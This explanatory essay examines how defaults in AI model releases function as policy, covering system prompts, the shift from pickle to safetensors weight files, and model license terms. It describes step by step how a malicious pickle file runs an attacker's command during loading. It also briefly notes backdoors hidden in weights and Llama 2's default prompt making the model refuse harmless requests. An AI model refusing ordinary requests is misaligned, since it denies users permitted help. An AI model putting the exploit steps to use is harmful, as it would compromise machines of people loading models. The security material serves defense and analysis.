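# How Default Settings in AI Model Releases Become Policy

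## What a release default is and why defaults persist

A provider, meaning a company or group that develops an AI model and releases or serves it, has to settle many other details at release, such as the file format, the license, how many requests an account may send, how long to keep logs, and often a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Many of these settings are defaults, which apply unless someone chooses otherwise. Providers often pick them for convenience, cost or speed, but their effects can go well beyond those concerns. In July 2023, for example, Meta published its language model Llama 2 with sample code that inserted a cautious system prompt, and developers who left the prompt in place found that the model refused harmless requests. Meta had announced no policy of refusing them, and it removed the prompt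 from the default code the following month.

### What a provider releases

A model's core is its weights, the numbers learned in training that it uses to turn an input into an output. Releasing a model means giving outsiders some degree of access to those weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. It describes a spectrum of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their training data and code.

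Most commercial releases fall between these ends. With hosted access, people use the model only through a particular application, such as a chatbot on a phone. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to a model that runs on the provider's machines. Some providers also offer fine-tuning through the API, in which the customer supplies new examples and the provider trains the existing model further on them to change its behavior. A provider can also let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight, whatever its license allows.

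The settings differ from level to level, and so does the provider's power to revise them later.

| Level of access | Typical settings | What the provider can change after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted application | System prompt, log retention, message limits, which model answers | All of these, for every user at once |
| API | Rate limits, log retention, model identifiers (the names that customers' software uses to call a model), retirement dates | All of these, within the terms of its contracts; the customer's own prompts and code stay with the customer |
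| API with fine-tuning | As for the API, plus who may fine-tune, which models, and on what data | All of these, including whether to offer fine-tuning at all |
| Downloadable weights | File format, license, suggested system prompt, chat template (the code that arranges prompt and messages into the text the model reads) | The files and terms offered with later downloads; copies already downloaded stay as they are |

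The last row differs in kind from the others. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the weights or make users adopt an update. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use and share it. Downstream developers, who build products or modified models on a provider's model, also inherit its flaws.

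Defaults are sometimes easier for users to escape in open-weight models than in hosted applications. A person who has downloaded the weights can delete the suggested prompt in a minute, while a person using a hosted application usually cannot edit its system prompt. However, the provider of an open-weight model can no longer delete the suggested prompt for everyone else. The company running a hosted application can easily correct its default, but it can just as easily change it without telling anyone.

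### Defaults, technical constraints and declared policies

Unlike a technical constraint, a default leaves some other option open to somebody. A model needs a certain amount of memory to run, for instance, and no customer or manager can remove that need by changing a setting. A constraint can become a default over time. If a provider has to cap requests because it is short of chips, but keeps the cap after the shortage ends, the cap is then a default, even if the documentation still lists the shortage as the reason.

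A declared policy is one that a provider has explicitly published as a rule, normally with a stated purpose. The clearest examples are frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Meta's framework defines risk levels and rules out releasing a model that reaches the "high" level. Outside checks on whether companies follow these frameworks are still limited, but outsiders can at least hold a company to what it wrote. A default file format or retention period often comes with no such written commitment. It may appear only in a code repository or on a help page, and the people who chose it may never have discussed whom it would affect.

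A default also constrains some people more than others. A company can edit its chatbot's system prompt, but the person using the chatbot cannot. Providers inherit defaults too, for example from the software library that saves their weights or from a standard license that other projects already use. In such cases, neither the provider nor the user may have chosen the default.

### Evidence that people keep defaults

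The best-known evidence comes from retirement saving. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan, a tax-favored retirement account. Employees were free to join or leave the plan both before and after the change. Participation was 49% among employees hired in the year before the change and 86% among those hired after it. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the company's preselected contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice.

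*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). That is large compared with the effects of other attempts to steer behavior; the article cites 0.23 for healthy-eating measures such as smaller plates. When the choice was yes or no, preselecting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average.

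The results varied widely around the average, however. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. Almost none of this variation came from sampling error. Effects were larger in consumer choices and seemed to be smaller in environmental ones, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment than about products.

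Jachimowicz and colleagues also looked at three explanations for why defaults work. People may read the default as a recommendation (endorsement), treat it as something they already have (endowment), or find it easier to leave alone (ease). Defaults had larger effects where the first two were at work. Ease made no measurable difference, but the studies hardly varied how difficult it was to switch, so that result deserves little weight. Institutions do vary that difficulty. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

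Most of these experiments record a single decision, and more recent work suggests that the effect can fade. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine firms that had introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year gives an increase in saving of 2.6 percentage points of income, but accounting for long-run behavior reduces the estimate to 0.6 points. Employees without automatic enrollment gradually raised their own contributions and closed much of the gap. Others changed jobs, lost employer contributions they were not yet entitled to, or withdrew the money.

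Acceptance of the yearly increases was also lower than the roughly 85% reported in earlier research. In the 21 plans for which Choi and colleagues had data, 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. Their sample of firms is small, and records from the fund manager Vanguard show acceptance of around 60%, but neither result fits the idea that people simply keep the default they are given.

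Defaults can also fail when a powerful party wants them to fail. Willis (2014) considered proposals to regulate online tracking through default settings in web browsers, and concluded that a default allowing tracking would probably be too "sticky" and a default against it too "slippery". A plausible reason is that the companies that profit from tracking also design many of the screens where people give or refuse consent.

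### From individuals to companies

All of this evidence concerns individuals, most of them making a choice outside their expertise. Model releases often go to companies, which have engineers who can rewrite a system prompt and lawyers who read the license. A company that pays for millions of requests a month has good reason to check the settings that affect its bill, and a large customer can negotiate terms that an ordinary user cannot. One would therefore expect defaults to influence companies less than they influence employees filling in a pension form.

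Defaults may nonetheless persist among professional users. An engineer with a deadline may copy the provider's sample code, reasonably assuming that the people who trained the model know which prompt suits it. This is the endorsement effect in a professional context. A customer who must apply for an exception to a log-retention rule is closer to the Chilean who needed a notarized statement than to the one who had only to tick a box. The reason may also have nothing to do with psychology. A company may keep a default because its other software depends on the format, or because its customers have already tested the product with the existing settings. Such defaults could well outlast those kept by inertia, because switching becomes harder as more systems rely on the setting.

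Default effects may persist even when software makes the choice. According to *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), language models also shift toward pre-filled values, by an amount that depends mainly on the surrounding wording. The studies of individuals are therefore a reason to look for default effects in AI releases, but only evidence of what recipients did can show that a given setting had one.

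### Software as a form of regulation

The idea that such settings could count as policy goes back to a debate about the early internet. The legal scholar Lessig (2000) argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that software and hardware regulate behavior online much as law does, because they determine how easy it is to stay anonymous, copy a file or censor speech. The basic protocols of the internet moved data without identifying the sender, which protected dissidents and hindered the police. This arrangement was neither natural nor permanent, because other people could write different code on top of the protocols.

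One of Lessig's examples is a website that admits only adults. It could ask for a digital certificate that confirms only the visitor's age, or for one that also reveals a name, an address and an occupation. Both would keep children out, but only the first would protect privacy. Which one people get depends on the designers and on what the market or the law rewards. Another example is RealJukebox, a music program that turned out to be inspecting users' hard disks and reporting back to its maker, which first defended the practice and then promised to stop. Lessig concluded that when government stays out, whoever writes the code does the regulating, and wanted the public to examine that code as critically as it examines legislation.

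Later writers examined the comparison with law. Tien, in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, stressed that people can think about a law before they act and officials have to decide to enforce it, whereas architecture shapes the situation in which people act and may escape their notice. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, treated software as a distinct kind of regulation that works by fixed rules rather than flexible standards and need not be transparent. A rate limit, for example, blocks requests beyond a set number, whether the sender is a spammer or a researcher testing the model for dangerous behavior.

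The argument fits AI releases less neatly in two ways. First, Lessig's strongest cases involve conditions that users could not change, while a default can by definition be changed, so its force depends on how many people leave it alone. Second, a model may not follow its system prompt, so the prompt's wording is weak evidence of its effect. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes policymakers who have begun to treat system prompts as a means of governing AI, often assuming that they control behavior stably, which the technical evidence does not consistently support. System prompts still matter, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) argues that they carry consequential values and are not systematically governed by anyone outside the organization that writes them.

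### A test for when a setting acts as policy

A setting can be counted as regulation if it changed what people other than the provider could do, know or prove, and if the effect lasted. Counting every setting that influences anyone would make the word too broad to be useful.

A license clause or a bar on fine-tuning affects what people can do, an undisclosed system prompt affects what they can know about the answers they receive, and a deletion schedule affects what they can later prove in court. The effect of a default is the difference between what happens under it and what would happen under another available setting. A default file format changes little if nearly every customer would choose it anyway. The provider's intention is irrelevant, because a setting chosen to save storage costs can destroy evidence as thoroughly as one chosen to hide something.

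The second half of the test concerns the default's effect, which may outlast the setting or end before it. A company that lengthens its retention period does not recover the logs it has already deleted. Conversely, a default can stay in the documentation for years after most customers have replaced it. With downloadable models, a provider may withdraw a default while copies of it remain in other people's code, so the withdrawal date does not establish when the effect ended.

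## Weight files: the move from pickle to safetensors

For years, the default format for saving and loading model weights was pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. A pickle file can run code on the computer that loads it. In 2022, Hugging Face released a safer format called safetensors. Few popular new models now depend on pickle, but the old default still has effects because many older pickle files remain available to download.

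### How loading a pickle file can run code

A Python program holds a model as a set of objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of numbers. Pickle can save almost any of them because it writes instructions for rebuilding each object. To load the file, Python runs those instructions in a small interpreter.

Most of these instructions do routine things like creating a list or adding a number to it. Others reach outside the file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe an import instruction, GLOBAL, which fetches a Python function by name, and an invocation instruction, REDUCE, which calls a function with arguments from the file. Ordinary models need both, for instance to call the function that reassembles an array. An attacker can use them like this:

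1. GLOBAL names `posix.system`, a function that passes commands to the operating system, and the interpreter puts that function on the stack.
2. The next instructions add a piece of text, which is the attacker's command.
3. REDUCE calls the function with that text, and the command runs with the permissions of whoever is loading the model.
4. The remaining instructions rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

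An attacker can have pickle generate the instructions. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Python class can define a method called `__reduce__` that returns a function and its arguments, and pickle then writes the call into the file. The command runs during loading, so inspecting the model afterward is too late. Security researchers have publicized the problem since at least 2011 and have found pickle models on the Hub that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

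### How safetensors stores the same numbers

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the three parts of a safetensors file. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and lists the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor (an array of numbers). The rest of the file contains the numbers. The library refuses headers above 100 MB so that nobody can use an enormous one to exhaust a computer's memory.

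Suppose a model has a single tensor called "embeddings", with 10 rows and 100 columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes up 4 bytes, so the tensor needs 10 × 100 × 4 = 4,000 bytes. Its header is:

```
{"embeddings":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[10,100],"data_offsets":[0,4000]}}
```

The two offsets count from the start of the number section. The tensor begins at byte 0 and ends just before byte 4,000, so its size is 4,000 bytes. This header is 71 characters long, plus one space of padding, which the format allows. The whole file takes up 8 + 72 + 4,000 = 4,080 bytes. A second tensor would have to start at offset 4,000, because the format permits no gaps.

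To load the tensor, a program looks up its name in the header and reads the bytes between the two offsets as numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so if an attacker writes `posix.system` into the header, the program treats it as the name of a tensor.

Safetensors is less flexible than pickle because a safetensors file cannot hold custom code or the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights belong to). *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes a general distinction between self-contained formats, which can restore a whole model, and formats that need someone to define the architecture first. Safetensors belongs to the second group, so the code for the architecture has to come from somewhere else.

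### How the default changed

Pickle became the standard format for sharing models mainly through PyTorch, the most popular library for developing them. Its `torch.save` function writes pickle and `torch.load` reads it, so developers who followed the usual instructions produced pickle files without choosing the format.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022, mainly for security. The format was also faster. According to Hugging Face, it cut the time to load the large language model BLOOM onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds. Two months later, PyTorch 1.13 added a restricted loading mode for pickle files, which users had to switch on.

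Before making safetensors the default in its own software, Hugging Face commissioned an outside audit from the security firm Trail of Bits, together with the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI. Two consultants spent a week on the code in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high. One medium finding was that the library did not check whether the header accounted for all the data. Someone could append bytes to make a file that was valid both as safetensors and as another format, such as ZIP, and two programs might then read different models from it. Hugging Face fixed this, and the rule against gaps also helps prevent such files.

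Dahlgren and colleagues also found that a utility for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run arbitrary code, though they could not determine how severe this was. Such a flaw is hard to avoid in a program that has to open pickle files. They recommended that safetensors replace its JSON with a custom binary layout, because programs interpret JSON in slightly different ways. The format still uses JSON.

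The three organizations published the results along with a plan. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face's widely used transformers library already preferred safetensors files if the user had installed the safetensors package. Hugging Face would next install that package automatically. It would then wait a few months, so that enough people had software that could open the files, before making safetensors the default format for saving new models. Most users would thus change format by updating a library, without making any decision about security.

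This did not affect models already on the Hub. For those, Hugging Face offered a conversion tool that creates a safetensors copy and proposes it to the model's owner as a pull request, which the owner can accept or ignore. Anyone can request a conversion for any public model. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion service, because it opened submitted pickle files with `torch.load`. The audit had pointed to this kind of weakness almost a year earlier.

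PyTorch changed its own default in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). `torch.load` now uses the restricted mode unless the user turns it off. The mode had already been available for more than two years. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, explains that in this mode the loader calls only functions on an approved list and cannot import others. The post cites a recent attack in which an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged large training runs, partly by inserting code into saved models.

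Programmers can still turn the restriction off, and some have done so for their users. *Fix* (gimdonghui, March 2025), a patch for a text-to-speech library, adds `weights_only=False` to the loading code to keep it compatible with PyTorch 2.6. The maintainers of flair, a library for analyzing text, also disabled the restricted mode because their models use functions that are not on the approved list. People who load a model through such a library get the old behavior, probably without knowing it.

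Hugging Face then gave up ownership of the format. It contributed safetensors to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, and on April 8 the project joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) states that the Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark, code repository and governance. A technical steering committee oversees the project. Hugging Face's two core maintainers remain on it and lead the daily work, so the company keeps a large say in technical decisions. Outside contributors can become maintainers through a documented process.

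The maintainers are also working with the PyTorch team on using safetensors inside PyTorch, which could eventually change the file format developers get when they save a model. The 2.6 release changed only how PyTorch loads pickle files, not whether it writes them.

### How many models have switched

The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026) quotes one of its executives calling safetensors a "de facto standard". Findings from independent studies are more mixed, partly because the studies cover different sets of models.

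*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to older models. In August 2024, the study selected Hub repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) that predated safetensors and whose owners had changed something in 2024, which left 1,032 out of almost a million. It identified each format from the contents of the file and followed its history through 4,889 recorded changes to model files. Only 418 of those changes added a safetensors file, and 95.7% of the 418 came from accepting one of the conversion tool's pull requests. After conversion, 98.7% of the repositories kept their old PyTorch files.

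Most owners never accepted a conversion. Of the tool's roughly 43,600 pull requests, owners had merged 13.9%, and 83.5% were still open. The merged share rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may distrust the tool or the format. They found 27 pull requests with real discussion, in which developers wanted proof that the converted model behaved the same, and some reported crashes or worse results. But these are a tiny fraction of the total, and many owners may not have looked at their pull requests. Although the tool made conversion easy, the default for an existing model was still no conversion, because ignoring a pull request left the pickle file unchanged.

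Kellas and colleagues studied popular models instead. They took ten measurements between January 2023 and March 2025, each covering every repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and identified formats by file extension. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file, and together those had 2.1 billion downloads a month. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) gives 500 million for the start of the two-year period, so downloads of repositories with pickle files apparently quadrupled after a safer format became available.

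Part of the explanation is that the Hub grew. The number of repositories above the threshold rose from 2,296 to 16,661 over the study. Another is that maintainers tend to keep old files. Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors accounted for 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion monthly downloads.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a model may consist of dozens of files, so the Hub normally counts requests for one small settings file to avoid counting the same download many times. The count for a repository with both formats therefore does not show which one people downloaded. Since the transformers library loads safetensors rather than pickle when it can, many of the 1.7 billion downloads probably involved no pickle file. Downloads from repositories with pickle and no safetensors alternative are a better indication of dependence on pickle, and these still exceeded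 400 million a month.

Developers still use pickle for several reasons. Many developers know PyTorch's own saving method best, and converting a model can cause compatibility problems. Some models contain objects that safetensors cannot store. People also add pickle files when they modify a model that originally had none. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file recording the training settings.

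Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that PyTorch's restricted mode would reject. Users of such models have to rely on scanners, which search files for suspicious functions. In one test, the scanner ModelScan missed 9 of 84 malicious files. In a test by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which the Hub uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Kellas and colleagues built an alternative, PickleBall, which analyzes the source code of a model's library and permits only the functions that the library needs. It blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's restricted mode.

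The newest figures are much lower. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The most popular of these files, with 7.2 million monthly downloads, was from OpenAI.

Kellas and colleagues included old repositories and Qin and colleagues did not, so the fall from 44.9% to 9.3% is not a trend over time. Qin and colleagues also used the Hub's scan results and their own loading tests, while Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. This difference probably matters less, since only 580 of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected turned out not to need pickle. Most of the gap therefore seems to be between old and new repositories, as one would expect if the new default changed what people published but left existing files alone. Safetensors is not the only reason for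 the move away from pickle, however, because many language models also circulate in GGUF, a format from 2023 that is designed for fast loading and does not use pickle either.

### What a safe file format leaves open

Safetensors prevents a weight file from running code when someone loads it, but it does not establish who made the file. A developer could put a name in the header's free-form text, but so could anyone else. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended adding a "signature", by which they meant a few fixed bytes that identify the file type, not a cryptographic proof of authorship.

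The format does not reveal tampering either. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could take over a trusted developer's account, or replace files during download or in a local cache. The paper is about malicious code, but the same access would let an attacker substitute different weights. If the new weights had the right shape, the file would load normally, because the safetensors library does not check the values and even accepts entries that are not valid numbers. To detect a substitution, users need a trusted checksum or signature from outside the file.

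Code can also arrive next to the weights. Some models have architectures that standard libraries do not support, so their developers publish Python files with them. If the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, the transformers library downloads and runs these files with the user's full permissions. Siddiq and colleagues counted 36,697 Hub repositories with custom code, or 1.74% of the total. One of their examples is DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are in safetensors. Chat templates are also code that developers ship with the weights.

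A model can load safely and still behave badly. Someone who controls the training can build in a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular input. The backdoor consists entirely of ordinary numbers, which safetensors stores like any others.

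## License terms: Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Kimi

A model's license determines who may use it, for what purposes, and what obligations they have to anyone who gets the model from them. Between 2023 and 2026, Google and DeepSeek replaced their own restrictive terms with standard permissive licenses, while Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, started with a nearly standard license and made it stricter. Many people who build on these models do not pass the license terms on, whether those terms are strict or permissive.

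### What the licenses require

| Model | Released | License | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; use policy; no using the model to improve other language models |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta's own | Same user threshold; use policy |
| Gemma, before version 4 | From February 2024 | Google's own | Use policy; every recipient must get a copy of the terms |
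| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the license text and notices |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | List of forbidden uses |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | Keep the license text and notices |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | Large products must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Moonshot's own | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement; large products must display the model's name |

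Meta presented Llama 2 as open source, but Fortune (2023) pointed out a clause that does not fit that description, which required any organization with more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release to ask Meta for a license. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* has the same threshold. It counts the users of all products that a company and its affiliates offer, whether or not those products use Llama, but only for the calendar month before the version's release. A company that reaches 700 million users a year later can therefore keep using that version without asking, though it would need permission for the next one. In effect, the clause applies to only a few of the world's largest technology companies at the time of release.

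Everyone else has to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses on a separate web page. The license incorporates this policy by reference, which makes it part of the agreement. Meta has relaxed one other term. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) reproduces a clause from the Llama 3 license that barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The licenses for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 no longer have that clause.

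Google's original terms for Gemma restricted uses but had no user threshold. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes two of the provisions. Anyone who redistributed Gemma, or a model derived from it, had to include a copy of the agreement, and the forbidden uses included sexually explicit content such as sexual chatbots. Google dropped these terms with Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. That license allows any use but requires anyone who redistributes the model to keep the license text and notices.

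DeepSeek had made a similar change more than a year earlier. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models among those with behavioral-use clauses, which forbid particular uses of a model. DeepSeek then released R1 under the MIT license, which has no such clauses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's own agreement as covering all of its models except the distilled ones, but that description fits only the older releases.

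Competition may explain part of the move toward permissive terms. In April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison said that Llama's license was becoming a liability because good alternatives now existed, and that its limits could be the deciding reason to choose another model. *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (Willison, 2026) includes the remark in a collection of notes on licenses that resemble open-source licenses but do not qualify as open source.

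Moonshot, by contrast, tightened its license terms. Kimi K2 used the MIT license with one added condition, which Willison (2026) quotes in full in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A company had to display the name "Kimi K2" in the interface of any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The Kimi K3 license keeps this requirement, with the name updated, and adds a stricter one for businesses that sell access to models they host. If such a business and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of the model.

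The two thresholds look alike but differ by a factor of twelve, because one is monthly and the other annual. The hosting rule is also based on a company's total revenue, not its revenue from Kimi, and unlike Llama's threshold, it can apply to a company that grows after the release. The newsletter Interconnected called the figure "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The rule also affects ordinary users, because the K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes and most people need a host to run them. When the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The matching prices are consistent with agreements between Moonshot and the hosts but do not prove that any exist.

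The name of a license can be misleading. Mistral released its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025 under a "modified MIT" license that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, as Willison noted. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* classifies the Kimi K2 license as "Permissive", but Chae and colleagues exclude modified MIT licenses from that category because they consider them partly restrictive. A company that screens models by category alone could miss the Kimi K2 license's requirement to display the model's name.

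### How a restriction is meant to reach derived models

Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model with a restrictive license, and another company builds a product on the result. The original provider may never have any contact with that company, so the restrictions have to reach it through the developer:

1. The license covers derived models as well as the original, so the developer cannot escape it by changing the weights.
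2. The developer has to give a copy of the license to everyone who receives the derived model.
3. The license contains the use policy or incorporates it by reference, so the company receives the list of forbidden uses along with the model.
4. The company has the same duty toward anyone who receives the model from it.

Some providers require distributors to show a model's origin. The Chinese developer MiniMax requires anyone who distributes its model, or a product that uses it, to include a copy of the license and display "Built with MiniMax AI". Anyone who uses the model to train or improve another model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "MiniMax". Users who never see the license can still tell from the name where to look for it.

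A model can also be subject to more than one license. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training other companies' models on R1's outputs. Chae and colleagues point out that these distilled models are subject to both the MIT license and the license of the original model. Meta's conditions therefore still apply to the versions based on Llama, even though DeepSeek released them under MIT.

Each step depends on someone passing on a document they have no use for. Nothing technical prevents a developer from uploading a fine-tuned Gemma 3 to Hugging Face and labeling it MIT.

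### What happens to the terms downstream

Laufer and colleagues examined how often this happens, using data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared the licenses of derived models with those of their parent models in 320,065 pairs. The license differed in 15% of pairs, or about 48,000, and the new one was usually more permissive. The Gemma license changed most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions. The developers in those cases were apparently offering rights they did not have.

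Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, but inattention could produce the same pattern. About 30% of the derived models had a model card, the page that describes a model, whose wording indicated that it was generated automatically. Developers who publish an automatically generated card may never have compared the two licenses.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for Python programs that load popular Hugging Face models and found 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models. They compared each model's license with those in the projects that used it. The licenses conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 comparisons. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific license and the project had only a permissive one. Among projects that used models with AI-specific licenses, just 0.4%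 kept a license of the same type.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The rate was 3.2% with a compatibility table from the European Commission and 1.1% with one from an earlier academic study. Jewitt and colleagues consider those tables inadequate because they were made for ordinary software and lack the clauses found in AI licenses. Their own table includes the rule that an application must carry the model's original terms, even if the application's code has a different license.

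Breaking that rule is less clearly a breach of the license than the study implies. The study identified a model's use by finding code that loads it by name. Such a project may contain no weights, and the user's computer then downloads them from Hugging Face, where the original license is available. An MIT label on the project would then apply to its code without changing the model's terms. The 35.5% figure is therefore stronger evidence that users will not learn about a restriction from the software they install than that developers have broken the license.

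Developers neglect the modest conditions of permissive licenses as well as restrictive terms, which suggests that they aren't just objecting to restrictions. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models that were labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and were known to be used in software with similar licenses. All three licenses require people to pass on the license text and copyright notice. Of the models, 95.8% came without the full license text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice naming the owner. Among the software projects, 74.2% had both.

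Large organizations did no better than individuals. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations on Hugging Face, seven included both the required license text and notice. One widely used model for comparing sentences lacked the license text, so the 907 applications that depended on it could not have copied the text from the model's page. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the links to applications preserved the notice.

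Jewitt and colleagues attribute the gap between models and software partly to the design of the two sites. GitHub projects conventionally have a separate license file, which is copied with the code. On Hugging Face, developers usually enter the license as a label on the model card, and the site does not enforce its policy of including the license text, so the default way of publishing a model leaves the text out.

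Omitting the license text from a model labeled MIT probably creates little practical risk. Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse may fall outside the license and expose users to copyright claims, but a developer who labeled a model MIT would have difficulty suing someone who relied on that label. Omitting the text matters more when the license contains restrictions, because readers can't tell from the label "gemma" or "llama4" which uses it forbids.

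### How common restrictive licenses are

Studies also seem to disagree about whether permissive licenses are becoming more or less common. Chae and colleagues found them on most leading models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) weighted models by downloads and reported a steep decline in licenses that allow open use, which were mainly replaced by licenses with use policies.

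| Study | What it counts | Permissive or open source | With use restrictions | No license stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most-downloaded models on January 11, 2026 | 61.4% | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of popular models in 2025 | 55.1% | 9.7% | 31.2% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Nearly 650,000 models that had a license in 2025 | 61.5% | 12.1% | Not included |

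Longpre and colleagues' yearly figures do not support their description of recent years. Open-use licenses accounted for 54.1% of downloads in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025, while licenses with use policies fell from 14.5% to 9.7%. The 2025 share of open-use licenses is lower than the average for all earlier years combined, so most of the decline probably happened before 2023. Models without a documented license made most of their gains at about the same time, rising from 17.3% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 29.5% in 2023, and then only to 31.2% in 2025.

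The count by Chae and colleagues covers a single day, so it cannot confirm or refute a trend. It also weights every model equally, while Longpre and colleagues weight models by downloads. Given these differences, the two results are compatible. Permissive licenses cover more than half of the popular models by either measure, and where their share has fallen, most of the difference has gone to models with no stated license.

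The share of models with use restrictions is harder to determine. Chae and colleagues found a use policy for 21.2% of the top 500 models. They did not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licenses mention it. Qwen models, mostly released under Apache 2.0, made up 19.2% of the top 500, so including them would raise the share to about 40%. For all models on Hugging Face, McDuff and colleagues put the current share at 12.1%, although their earlier work had found it above 20% after rapid growth from mid-2022. More models now have such restrictions, but their share does not seem to have kept rising.

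### Whether use restrictions work

Supporters of use restrictions want developers to be able to publish a model without allowing every use of it. McDuff and colleagues built an online tool that generates "responsible AI licenses", in which developers can add up to 15 optional prohibitions to ten standard ones. People created 308 licenses with it in 14 months. The researchers also found that the major providers' licenses share some prohibitions, such as those on harassment. Similar wording makes it easier for a company that uses several models to know what it may do. These findings show that developers want such clauses, but not that the clauses have prevented any harm.

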